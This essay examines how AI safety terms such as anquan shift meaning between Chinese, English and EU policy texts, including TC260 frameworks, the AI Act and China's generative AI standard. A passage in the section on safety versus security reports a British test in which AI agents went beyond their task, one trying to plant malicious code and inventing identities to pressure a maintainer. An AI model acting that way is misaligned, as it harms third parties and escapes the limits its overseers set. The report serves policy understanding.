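# How AI safety terms change meaning between Chinese, English and EU policy texts

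## The policy texts, their languages and how meaning can shift between them

Governments describe the artificial intelligence they want with a few adjectives, such as "safe", "secure", "reliable", "trustworthy", "controllable" and "human-centred". These words recur in Chinese policy statements, United Nations resolutions and European Union law. Matching English words can hide differences in meaning, because much of the English is translated, and Chinese and English divide the concepts differently. The Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", so a translator working into English has to choose one, and a translator working into Chinese has to find a second word for "safe and secure".

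Translation drift is a change in what a term conveys when someone translates it into another language or retranslates it later. How much the drift matters depends partly on who issued the documents, in which languages, and whether they are binding.

### The documents

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's statement of principles on international AI governance, at the Belt and Road Forum of 17 and 18 October 2023. Days later, China's UN ambassador sent it to the Secretary-General "for your reference" and had it circulated at the General Assembly (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). The Initiative consists of eleven proposals and is not legally binding. The official English version, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), introduces the proposals with "we would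 like to suggest the following".

The follow-up, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, came out in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), the World AI Conference and its high-level governance meeting published it, so the formal issuer is a conference, not a ministry. The plan's thirteen points call on "all parties" to act and don't create duties either. China has since added to these texts. 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese engineering research centre, reports that July 2026 saw the release of a plan for AI cooperation and development and a signing ceremony for the agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization, which is to have its seat in Shanghai.

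TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, has published a much longer text, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which catalogues risks, technical countermeasures and advice for people who develop, deploy, operate and use AI systems. Version 1.0 appeared in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. The committee says it issued both to carry out the Initiative. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

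None of the three is law. DataGuidance's overview, *China*, classes version 1.0 as guidance rather than a mandatory regulation or national standard. The later versions take the same form, and TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states in its preface that it aims for consensus on practice. Carnegie Endowment (2025) treats version 2.0 as evidence of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks, which seems the right way to read it. Such guidance can still lead to formal standards. In *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, expected the five risk levels in version 2.0 to prompt new national standards, and TC260 was already inviting experts to work on one.

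At the UN, the main text is General Assembly resolution 78/265. Mishra's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reported that the Assembly adopted the United States-led draft without a vote. SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* described the resolution as non-binding, with more than 120 co-sponsors. The draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), is marked "Original: English". The Chinese version, *抓住安全、可靠和值得信赖的人工智能系统带来的机遇，促进可持续发展* (UN General Assembly, 2024), is also an official UN text, but UN translators chose its wording, so it is weak evidence of how Beijing would phrase the same ideas.

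Unlike the other texts, the AI Act is law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU has since amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force from 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The amendments kept the declared aim of promoting "human-centric and trustworthy AI", stated in the first recital, but changed when some rules apply. Under the timetable in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), most rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 or, for AI built into certain regulated products, on 2 August 2028.

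| Document | Date | Issuer | Languages | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Chinese government | Chinese, with an official English version | None; statement of principles |
| Resolution 78/265 | 21 March 2024 | UN General Assembly | Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian, Spanish | Non-binding |
| AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) | In force 1 August 2024; amendments in force 27 July 2026 | European Parliament and Council of the EU | 24 EU languages | Binding; some rules apply only from 2027 or 2028 |
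| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | TC260 | Chinese, with an official English version | Guidance |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan | 26 July 2025 | World AI Conference and high-level meeting, Shanghai | Chinese, with an official English version | None; call for action |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | TC260 | Chinese and English in one file | Guidance |
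| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | TC260 | Chinese and English in one file | Guidance |

### Four kinds of English text

An English AI policy text may be authentic, meaning that this language version has legal authority of its own. The European Union publishes its regulations, including the AI Act, in 24 official languages. All 24 versions are equally authentic, and courts have rules for cases where two versions disagree. German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad* each cover both safety and security, much as Chinese *anquan* does. Chinese is not an official EU language, so a Chinese version of the AI Act is always a translation for reference.

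Most of the Chinese documents in the table reach foreigners through an official English version, meaning one supplied by the body that issued the Chinese original. The European reprint of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) carries a disclaimer that the committee supplied the English. China (2025) likewise submitted the Initiative in both languages to a UN commission on science and technology. An official translation is not necessarily literal. In its point about supplying AI products abroad, the Initiative's Chinese text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, asks suppliers to respect other countries' sovereignty, abide strictly by their laws and accept the jurisdiction of those laws (接受他国法律管辖). The official English stops at "strictly abide by their laws" and omits the clause on jurisdiction, which is arguably the most concrete part of the sentence.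 Readers who don't know Chinese cannot tell from the English that anything is missing.

The official English versions of Chinese policy texts may also be the source for translations into other languages. China had the Initiative circulated at the UN in a document marked "Original: English", although a Chinese text exists. It also had the Action Plan circulated there, and the Spanish version, United Nations' *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (2025), likewise gives English as the original. If that label is accurate, a diplomat who reads the plan in Spanish is reading a translation of a translation, which reflects the English translators' choices.

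Research groups such as Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Stanford's DigiChina project also translate Chinese documents for foreign analysts, as do individual commentators. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, for instance, translates the Cyberspace Administration's statement on version 2.0, which hopes for a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" AI ecosystem. These unofficial translations can be more careful than official ones, but the choice of "safe" over "secure" is still the translator's, and different translators habitually choose different words.

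Terms can also change when journalists paraphrase policy texts. Two days after TC260 released a document with "AI Safety" in its English title, Qiu (2024), in *Governance framework promotes AI security*, described it to *China Daily* readers as a framework on "artificial intelligence security". The article doesn't show that the committee was mainly concerned with cybersecurity, because journalism, even in a state newspaper, is poor evidence of an issuer's wording.

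### Merger, split and substitution

Drift takes a few recurring forms. The examples below are invented.

- **Merger:** two different source terms become one target term. An English rule asks for "a safe and secure door", and the Chinese copy asks for an anquan door.
- **Split:** one source term becomes different target terms. A factory schedules two sessions of anquan training, and the English notice lists "safety training" on Monday and "security training" on Tuesday.
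- **Substitution:** the translator renders a term with a word that normally translates a different term. An English label reads "secure lock", and the Chinese label reads kekao (可靠) lock, which anyone translating it back would call a "reliable lock".

The title page of Framework 3.0 translates anquan in two ways, as any competent translator would. It is "Safety" in the document's name and the "security" in "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. Other inconsistencies look like carelessness. In the same file's table of contents, one category of risk (衍生安全风险, the wider social consequences of AI) is "secondary" in the chapter on risks and "derivative" in the chapter on countermeasures. An English reader could waste time looking for a difference between the two, although the Chinese term is the same.

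The forms also differ in how easily a reader can notice them. A merger leaves no trace in the target text because the second term is gone. A split is visible but misleading, since two words suggest two ideas. Substitution is probably the hardest to spot, because the sentence reads normally and a reader can find the change only by comparing it with the source.

### The Chinese terms

| Chinese | Pinyin | Literal sense | Usual English renderings |
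|---|---|---|---|
| 安全 | anquan | at peace and whole; free from danger | safe, safety; secure, security |
| 可靠 | kekao | that one can lean on | reliable; "secure" in UN texts |
| 可信 | kexin | that one can believe | trusted, credible or trustworthy, by context |
| 值得信赖 | zhide xinlai | worthy of trust | trustworthy, especially in UN texts |
| 可控 | kekong | that one can control | controllable |
| 以人为本 | yi ren wei ben | taking people as the root | people-centred, human-centric |

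The syllable ke (可) works like the English ending "-able". Both leave out the agent, so kekong doesn't specify who controls, nor kexin who believes. The syllable xing (性) turns an adjective into a noun for a quality, so 可靠性 is "reliability" and 可控性 is "controllability". Anquan can be a noun or an adjective without changing form.

The right-hand column records usual practice, but translators sometimes depart from it. Some use both "security" and "safety" for anquan. A Chinese industry pledge of July 2025, which IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reproduces in both languages, has a single anquan in its Chinese title and "Security and Safety" in its English one. "Trustworthy", by contrast, translates two Chinese terms, zhide xinlai in resolution 78/265 and kexin in Framework 3.0, so a reader who compares the two documents in English can't see that the Chinese wording differs.

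### A difference in wording and a difference in rules

Official English texts can use different words for the same Chinese terms. In the 2023 Initiative, China called for improving four qualities of AI technology: 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性. The official English has "secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". The Chinese text of the Action Plan, in Huanqiu's *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (2025), lists the same four nouns in the same order, but its official English has "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness", as reproduced in the Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf's *Global AI Governance Action Plan (Full Text)* (2025). The English version of the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), published by the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, had already used this newer set a year earlier.

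The Chinese list doesn't support the conclusion that China moved from a security agenda to a safety agenda between 2023 and 2025, though an analyst with only the English versions might report such a move. Somebody may have changed the English to sound more like the international discussion of AI safety, but that would be a decision about how to address foreigners. Evidence of a change in policy would have to come from what Chinese rules require.

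A term can also stay the same while the rule behind it changes. Under the AI Act, an AI system that serves as a "safety component" of a product can be classed as high-risk, with the obligations that follow. In 2026 the legislators kept the term but narrowed its definition. The European Union explains in the recitals that the test is now whether the provider intends the system to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. A system that only assists users, optimises performance or adds convenience does not qualify. This change did not come from translation, and searching for "safety component" in the old and new texts would not reveal it.

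A definition can also restrict a term in ways the adjectives do not suggest. In resolution 78/265, the General Assembly defined "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems as a single phrase, listing further qualities such as human-centric, reliable, explainable and ethical, and never defined "secure" separately. The same clause limits the phrase to the non-military domain, so the resolution does not cover military AI systems, however safe, secure or trustworthy they may be. The Chinese version keeps this limit (非军事领域), regardless of how it translates the adjectives.

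## Safe and secure: one Chinese word for two English ones

Engineers who write in English usually use "safety" to mean freedom from accidental harm, such as a fire, a software fault or a driver's lapse of attention, and "security" to mean protection against people who intend harm, such as burglars, hackers and spies. The two can conflict. A fire exit that opens at a push helps people escape a burning building, but it also makes it easier for a thief to leave with stolen goods. The door's designer has to trade safety against security, and it helps to have a separate word for each.

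### Exceptions in English

Everyday English doesn't keep to this distinction. "Food safety" means that food is not contaminated, and "food security" means that people have enough of it, so a drought threatens food security even though nobody intends it. Police forces deal mostly with people who intend harm, yet many describe their work as public safety.

"AI safety" is another exception, since an English document with "safety" in its title may be largely about hostile acts. In November 2023, China, the United States, the European Union and others signed a declaration at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, the signatories noted the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The British and American governments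 announced AI safety institutes at the same summit. Part of the institutes' work was to test whether models could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, which an engineer would class as a security matter.

The distinction is even harder to apply to AI agents, which are systems that act on their own over many steps. Zhang (2026), in *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为*, reported for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua on a British test in which agents had to complete a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, the testers found 19 actions that clearly went beyond the task. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the testers found no actual harm. The testers had also deliberately opened internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards.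 Under the engineer's definition this was an accident, because no human intended the attack, but the maintainer had to respond exactly as they would to an attacker. An English writer has to choose between "safety incident" and "security incident", while a Chinese writer can leave the question open because anquan covers both.

### Why anquan covers both

Anquan means the absence of danger, without specifying where the danger might come from. Speakers indicate that with the noun they put in front. Food safety is 食品安全, with the word for foodstuffs, and food security is 粮食安全, with the word for grain. Road safety is 交通安全 and national security is 国家安全. Chinese speakers find compounds like these no more confusing than English speakers find the English terms.

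Chinese also has a narrower word, anbao (安保), for protection against hostile acts, as in guarding a stadium. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Chinese publications use it to distinguish nuclear security (核安保) from nuclear safety (核安全). A Chinese writer can therefore make the distinction, but the Global AI Governance Initiative, the Shanghai Declaration and the Global AI Governance Action Plan never use anbao.

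The word 安全 becomes ambiguous when it follows "artificial intelligence" (人工智能安全), because AI can be either the source of the danger or the thing in danger, as when someone steals or tampers with a model. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) describes a wide range of meanings, from the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests internationally to the cybersecurity of AI models and "content security", which means keeping politically sensitive material out of what people see.

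Some analysts, including Sheehan, therefore write "safety/security" where the Chinese is ambiguous. Sheehan picks one word where the context seems clear. The slash marks the ambiguity, but it can leave the meaning unclear. For example, China's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required companies to carry out "safety/security evaluations", in Sheehan's translation. He explains that the purpose was to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed people's economic and social rights. Readers would not have expected that from either English word, so the explanation was more useful here than the choice of word.

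### How German and Spanish versions of the AI Act cope

The AI Act must also work as law in German and Spanish, where *Sicherheit* and *seguridad* are as broad as *anquan*. The drafters handle this mainly by using narrower words alongside the broad one.

The Act's "safety component" is a *Sicherheitsbauteil* in German and a *componente de seguridad* in Spanish, and either term could by itself mean a burglar alarm. The definition in Article 3 rules out that reading by tying the term to the health and safety of persons or property, and the 2026 amendments kept that link when they narrowed the definition. The recitals of the 2024 text also state that components intended solely for cybersecurity purposes should not qualify as safety components. This statement is useful in Spanish, where *ciberseguridad* is on its face a kind of *seguridad*, though it may seem obvious to English readers, who have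 separate words for safety and security.

Adjectives also help distinguish safety from security in languages that use one word for both. The Act's definition of the systemic risk of general-purpose AI models lists negative effects on "safety" and, as the next item, "public security". The German has *die Sicherheit, die öffentliche Sicherheit* and the Spanish *la seguridad, la seguridad pública*. Read alone, each version looks like a general term followed by one of its parts. A German court can reason that the legislators would not have listed the same thing twice, and it can check the English version, which has equal authority and uses two words.

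So a language with one word for both safety and security can support a precise rule, provided that drafters define their terms and courts can compare versions. The Chinese policy texts on international AI governance don't define anquan, and no court will ever interpret them, so foreign readers have to rely on the translation.

### From "secure" to "safety" in China's official English

Official translators rendered 安全性, the first term in the list 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性, as "secure" in the 2023 Initiative and as "safety" from 2024 on. In the Chinese texts that China submitted to the UN, the list is the same except that the Declaration and the Action Plan add "and" (和) before the last term.

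The change from "secure" to "safety" extends well beyond the formula. The table counts every use of anquan in the three Chinese texts by its official English translation, with "cybersecurity" included under "security".

| Text | Uses of anquan | "Safe" or "safety" | "Secure" or "security" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Shanghai Declaration (2024) | 12 | 8 | 4 |
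| Global AI Governance Action Plan (2025) | 18 | 12 | 6 |

The English Initiative from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs never uses "safe" or "safety". This is consistent but not always accurate. One of the six cases is 社会安全, the safety of society, which the Initiative makes a precondition for developing AI. The English version says "on the premise of ensuring social security", which will make most English readers think of pensions. Chinese has a different term for those, 社会保障. The closing proposal, on a possible international institution for AI, refers to "AI development, security, and governance". A translator working a year later would probably have written "safety" instead of "security" there.

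The later translations use "security" for data, networks and software, and "safety" for AI itself, which roughly matches the engineer's distinction. The English Declaration from the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office translates 安全性 both ways. It is "safety" in the opening formula, but "security" of systems and applications further down, where the signatories promise to prevent hacking and malware.

The English Action Plan from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs is sometimes inconsistent in translating 安全 (anquan). It translates the word as "security" in a reference to standards on 安全, industry and ethics, although nothing nearby concerns attackers. But it refers to "technical safety guidelines" for open-source communities, where one might expect "security". In one clause, the translators added "safety" where the Chinese has no 安全. The Chinese calls for sharing threat information (威胁信息共享), a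 cybersecurity expression, and for mechanisms to handle emergencies, while the English calls for an emergency response to "AI safety risks and threats". Measuring China's interest in AI safety by counting "safety" in the English text would therefore include a use that has no equivalent in the Chinese.

By July 2024, the people writing the official English versions of Chinese AI documents had apparently begun to treat "AI safety" as the name of the subject. This was probably not one translator's taste, since the Communist Party's translators also wrote "safety" that month, and TC260 used it in an English title in September. The Bletchley summit is a plausible cause. It took place about two weeks after Xi announced the Initiative, and it made "AI safety" the label for a diplomatic process that included China. However, no document gives a reason for the change. A difference in house style could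 explain some of it, because the government issued the Initiative, while a conference in Shanghai issued both later texts.

The change in the English translation is not evidence of a new policy. Sheehan argues that Chinese views on AI safety shifted in these years, but his evidence is what Chinese scientists and officials wrote and did, such as research papers, public statements and a document on ethical norms. He also notes that Party leaders had for years wanted AI to be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", in contexts that suggested they meant national security and sovereign control over the technology. If so, "secure" may have been a fair translation in 2023 of what the formula had usually meant. The same Chinese word may then have taken on a different meaning.

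The verb in the Chinese formula does change. In the Initiative, countries are to keep raising (不断提升) the four qualities of AI technology, while in the Declaration and the Action Plan they are to ensure (确保) these qualities as AI develops. Raising safety means improving on the current level, whereas ensuring it implies some level that AI must reach. The official English keeps most of this difference, with "make AI technologies more secure" in the Initiative and "ensuring" in the other two texts. One verb in the preambles of non-binding texts is thin evidence, but the change is in the Chinese wording itself.

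### The Third Plenum sentence

The best-known attempt to settle what anquan means in a Chinese AI text concerns half a sentence in the resolution from the Communist Party's Third Plenum. The Central Committee held this meeting, which sets economic and social policy for several years, from 15 to 18 July 2024. ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* describes the resolution as a 50-page document with 300 reform measures to be completed by 2029. The half-sentence, in section 51, is 建立人工智能安全监管制度 ("establish an AI anquan supervision system").

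The Institute of Party History and Literature, a body under the Central Committee, produced the official English translation, in which China will "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's more direct translation is "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

Both translations use "safety", so the more literal one doesn't resolve the ambiguity of anquan. They differ over jianguan (监管), which can mean anything from supervision to regulation. "Oversight" is milder than "regulation", which would get more attention from a company wondering whether to expect binding rules. The official translation is also inconsistent, since one sentence earlier, where the resolution calls for 监管 of biological risks, it uses "monitoring". It also adds "to ensure", whereas the Chinese just puts the nouns side by side, roughly "AI safety supervision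 system".

Sheehan defends the translation "safety" by pointing to where the clause appears. Readers can follow the argument word by word in China Daily's bilingual text, because section 51 uses anquan seven times within a few lines.

| Chinese in section 51 | Official English |
|---|---|
| 公共安全 | public security |
| 大安全大应急框架 | overall safety and emergency response framework |
| 安全生产 | workplace safety |
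| 食品药品安全 | food and drug safety |
| 生物安全 | biosafety and biosecurity |
| 网络安全 | cybersecurity |
| 人工智能安全 | the safety of artificial intelligence |

The section deals with emergency command, disaster relief, accidents at work, contaminated food and medicines, and biological hazards. Sheehan concludes that the clause refers to large-scale AI threats to the public, comparable to natural and industrial disasters or threats to public health. He is most confident that it does not refer to politically unwelcome output from generative AI, because the resolution deals with that in a separate section.

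His argument from exclusion is strong, because if the Party's drafters put content control in one place and AI anquan in another, they presumably had different problems in mind. The argument from the neighbouring items is also good, but it establishes less than the word "safety" might suggest. The closest neighbour is cybersecurity, which is clearly a security matter and shares a sentence with AI in both languages. The whole section also belongs to a chapter on national security. For biological risks, the translators wrote both "biosafety" and "biosecurity", evidently because one English word would not cover both pathogens escaping by accident and people stealing or misusing them. They could have written "the safety and security of artificial intelligence" on the same grounds. The position of the clause shows what scale of danger the drafters had in mind, but not whether the danger is accidental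 or hostile. The list includes both food poisoning and cyberattacks, which suggests that the drafters saw no need to separate the two kinds.

Later documents clarified the meaning only a little. Sheehan reports that an official explainer mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, a much looser idea of safety than disaster prevention. A follow-up article in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, came closer to international usage and called for research into "frontier safety technology". Singer and colleagues identify its writer as a senior official in Jiangsu Province, so it carries less authority than the explainer. Sheehan concluded that it was still unclear exactly which risks the Party meant.

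TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 covers this in more detail. The China Media Project describes TC260's job as adding detail to cybersecurity policies set at the top so that the industry can follow them. This cybersecurity role is another reason not to exclude hostile acts from the meaning of anquan.

### When context settles the meaning

These cases suggest some working rules for interpreting anquan in a policy text. A fixed compound such as 食品安全 or 网络安全 has one established English equivalent, which settles the meaning. A stated threat is nearly as reliable a guide, as when the Shanghai Declaration mentions hackers in the same sentence. A list of similar items, as in section 51, narrows the meaning but may still allow both senses.

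The four-part formula, by contrast, names no threat and nothing that needs protecting, and the neighbouring words are abstract. "Reliability" suggests engineering, which favours "safety". "Controllability" could favour either word, depending on whether the fear is a machine that escapes control or a foreign supplier that cuts off access. "Fairness" doesn't bear on the question. Both "secure" and "safety" are defensible here, so the official translators could switch from one to the other without a change in the Chinese. For the formula, "safety/security" is probably the right translation, though it is awkward. For the Third Plenum clause, "safety" is reasonable if the reader also learns the context.

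### The names of institutions

Institutions that work abroad often choose a separate English name. In February 2025, a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. An English-language op-ed described it as "China's version of an AI Safety Institute". Its Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

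The English name omits "research", replaces "network" with "association", and puts "safety" before "development". "Network" is the better description, because Singer and colleagues describe the body as a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and ministry research centres. An earlier English name was much closer to the Chinese. In September 2024 Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

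The order matters because "development and anquan" is a stock pair in Chinese policy, with development first. The Initiative calls on countries to put equal emphasis on 发展和安全, and the Third Plenum resolution calls for high-quality development and a high level of anquan to reinforce each other. Official translators write "development and security" in both places. A Chinese official who reads the association's name will probably recognise this pair, in which anquan is a broad national concern to be balanced against growth. A foreigner who reads "AI Safety and Development" will think of the AI safety institutes in London and Washington. Both readings suit the organisation, since Singer and colleagues find that its experts are seriously worried about catastrophic risks, while the government's immediate priority is growth.

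Nobody has published the reasons for the association's English name. Singer and colleagues report that the association's main function is to represent China in international discussions and that it doesn't appear to test models at home, so foreigners are the main audience for the English name. The founders may have chosen it to give that audience a misleadingly good impression, although the Chinese name was never secret. They may also simply have wanted an acronym that people would recognise next to "AISI", the usual abbreviation for an AI safety institute.

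On 14 February 2025, days after the Chinese founders launched in Paris with "Safety" at the front of their English name, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. These all involve people who intend harm, so his reasoning closely follows the engineer's distinction. The press release from the responsible government department, DSIT (2025), called the change a "reset" and linked the institute's work to national security. The American institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that uses neither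 word.

Chinese has no obvious way to show that the British institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name. In August 2026 Zhang called the renamed body 英国人工智能安全研究所, the "UK AI anquan research institute", and a Xinhua report of October 2026, reprinted as Eastmoney's *英国机构呼吁加强前沿AI安全管理* (2026), uses the same name. This is also the usual Chinese for "AI Safety Institute", so it doesn't distinguish the old name from the new one. A writer could try anbao for the new one, but that would suggest security guards and bag searches. German has the same problem because *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut* fits both names, so readers in either language will learn of the change only if they are given the English.

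They may not lose much in this case. The AI Security Institute's website still describes the goal as advanced AI that is "safe, secure and beneficial". According to the October report, the institute had by then evaluated more than 55 models before their public release and was recommending eight practices to AI developers. One of these is to assess alignment, meaning whether a system behaves as people intend. This is a safety question even in the engineer's sense, because a misaligned system can do harm that nobody wanted. The institute works on both accidents and attacks under either English name, so anquan describes its work rather well.

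## What China, the EU and the United States count as AI safety

Readers can't tell from the translation of anquan (安全) as "safety" which dangers a government has in mind. China's chatbot rules deal mostly with the content of answers, while its newer policy guidance also covers AI that helps people build weapons or escapes human control. EU law treats AI safety much like the safety of lifts and medical devices. The United States has no general AI statute, so its usage comes from executive orders and voluntary frameworks, which a new president can withdraw.

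### China's standard for generative AI

The most specific Chinese account of anquan is in a technical standard for services that generate text, images, audio or video. The standard adds detail to the Interim Measures on generative AI, the government's binding but rather abstract rules of July 2023. Bit Wise explains in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that developers have to submit paperwork to the authorities before they offer the public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The standard describes the tests and documents they need.

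The final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five classes, in this order:

| Class | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that violates core socialist values | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system; undermining national unity; promoting terrorism; pornography | 50 |
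| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering someone's physical or mental health; defamation; breach of privacy | 20 |
| Failure to meet the needs of specific services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, finance or critical infrastructure | 20 |

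The list of risks hardly changed during drafting. The first version, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), already had 31 risks in the same five classes.

Developers test their own models. They write a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, update it at least once a month and put a sample of the questions to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk. The drafts set the sample at 1,000 questions or more, so a model could give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. All failures count equally, whether the answer is a text promoting terrorism or a useless reply to a medical question.

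The order of the list is weak evidence of the drafters' priorities, and the minimum numbers of questions are a better guide. These total 1,130, and three-quarters concern the first two classes. Developers also need a library of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering, with at least 200 for each political risk and 100 for each kind of discrimination. The other three classes have no keyword minimum. Bit Wise concludes that political censorship is the standard's "bottom line".

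China's chatbot standard requires more test questions on its nine discrimination risks (450 in total) than on its eight political risks (400). It also requires at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups. A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive topic, because the chatbot has to discuss politics in acceptable terms. In the drafts, a model failed if it refused more than 5% of a sample of the questions it should answer.

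Physical injury, which many English speakers would think of first, appears only in one item of the fourth class and by implication in the fifth. The standard also tells providers to check models for backdoors, watch for malicious inputs and keep training systems separate from those that serve users. An engineer would call these measures security, but none of them is among the 31 risks. A companion draft on training data has a similar emphasis. According to Georgetown's CSET, which translated it as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, the draft's idea of safety and security includes protecting people physically and preventing disinformation, but also censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

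### The clause on long-term risks

One version of the standard, which TC260 published as a technical document on 29 February 2024 under the title *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), added a clause on long-term risks. Providers were to pay close attention to these risks and be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. They were also to focus on the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

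The document became a draft national standard on 17 May 2024. That draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), dropped the clause, and the main text of the final standard doesn't include it either.

| Version | Date | Clause on long-term risks |
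|---|---|---|
| First draft | 11 October 2023 | No |
| Technical document | 29 February 2024 | Yes |
| Draft national standard | 17 May 2024 | No |
| Final national standard | 25 April 2025 | Not in the main text |

The deletion of the clause on extreme risks is poor evidence that Chinese regulators had lost interest in them. The clause set no test or threshold, so it fit poorly among requirements that an inspector can check, and the subject appeared nowhere else in the technical document. Four months after the drafters dropped it, TC260 covered some of the same dangers in the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. However, the clause was worded as a requirement that companies "shall" pay attention, while the Framework is only guidance, so the subject moved to a document with less influence on licensing.

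The generative AI standard is only "recommended", but companies have good reason to follow it. Bit Wise reports that the authorities run their own tests before they approve a model. According to NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, provincial offices of the internet regulator often demand better scores than the standard requires. NetEase advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000. The rules on training data are probably less strict in practice, since several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the requirements to trace sources and protect intellectual property are hard to enforce.

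### The dispute over the 2024 company pledge

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a set of "AI Safety Commitments". They include most of the country's leading developers, such as DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The companies promised to fund dedicated safety teams, to test models by methods such as red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and to protect their data and infrastructure. They also promised more transparency and more research on the safety of frontier AI, particularly AI agents and robots.

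Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw the pledge as a sign of convergence. The China Media Project quotes him as finding "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks, and "a surprising consensus" among leading developers. Details from Concordia AI lend this some support. The pledge resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024, which three Chinese companies had signed. The government think tank that followed up on the pledge asked for details of safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. When it encouraged companies to share their methods, it referred to OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies for handling severe risks.

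Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, replied in July 2025 that the signatories probably understand "AI safety and security" as a Party-led effort that puts political security first. Ten of the 17 had contributed to the generative AI standard. Work on it had begun by February 2024, so they knew what the regulator meant by anquan when they signed.

Colville also examined sample test questions that are sold as a supplement to the standard and were partly produced by a key body in its drafting. In these questions, advocacy of human rights counts as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public artwork as possible terrorism or extremism. He then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and produced statements about the government's efforts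 to protect traditional culture. Alibaba's model recommended some programmes but also promoted government-sponsored ones.

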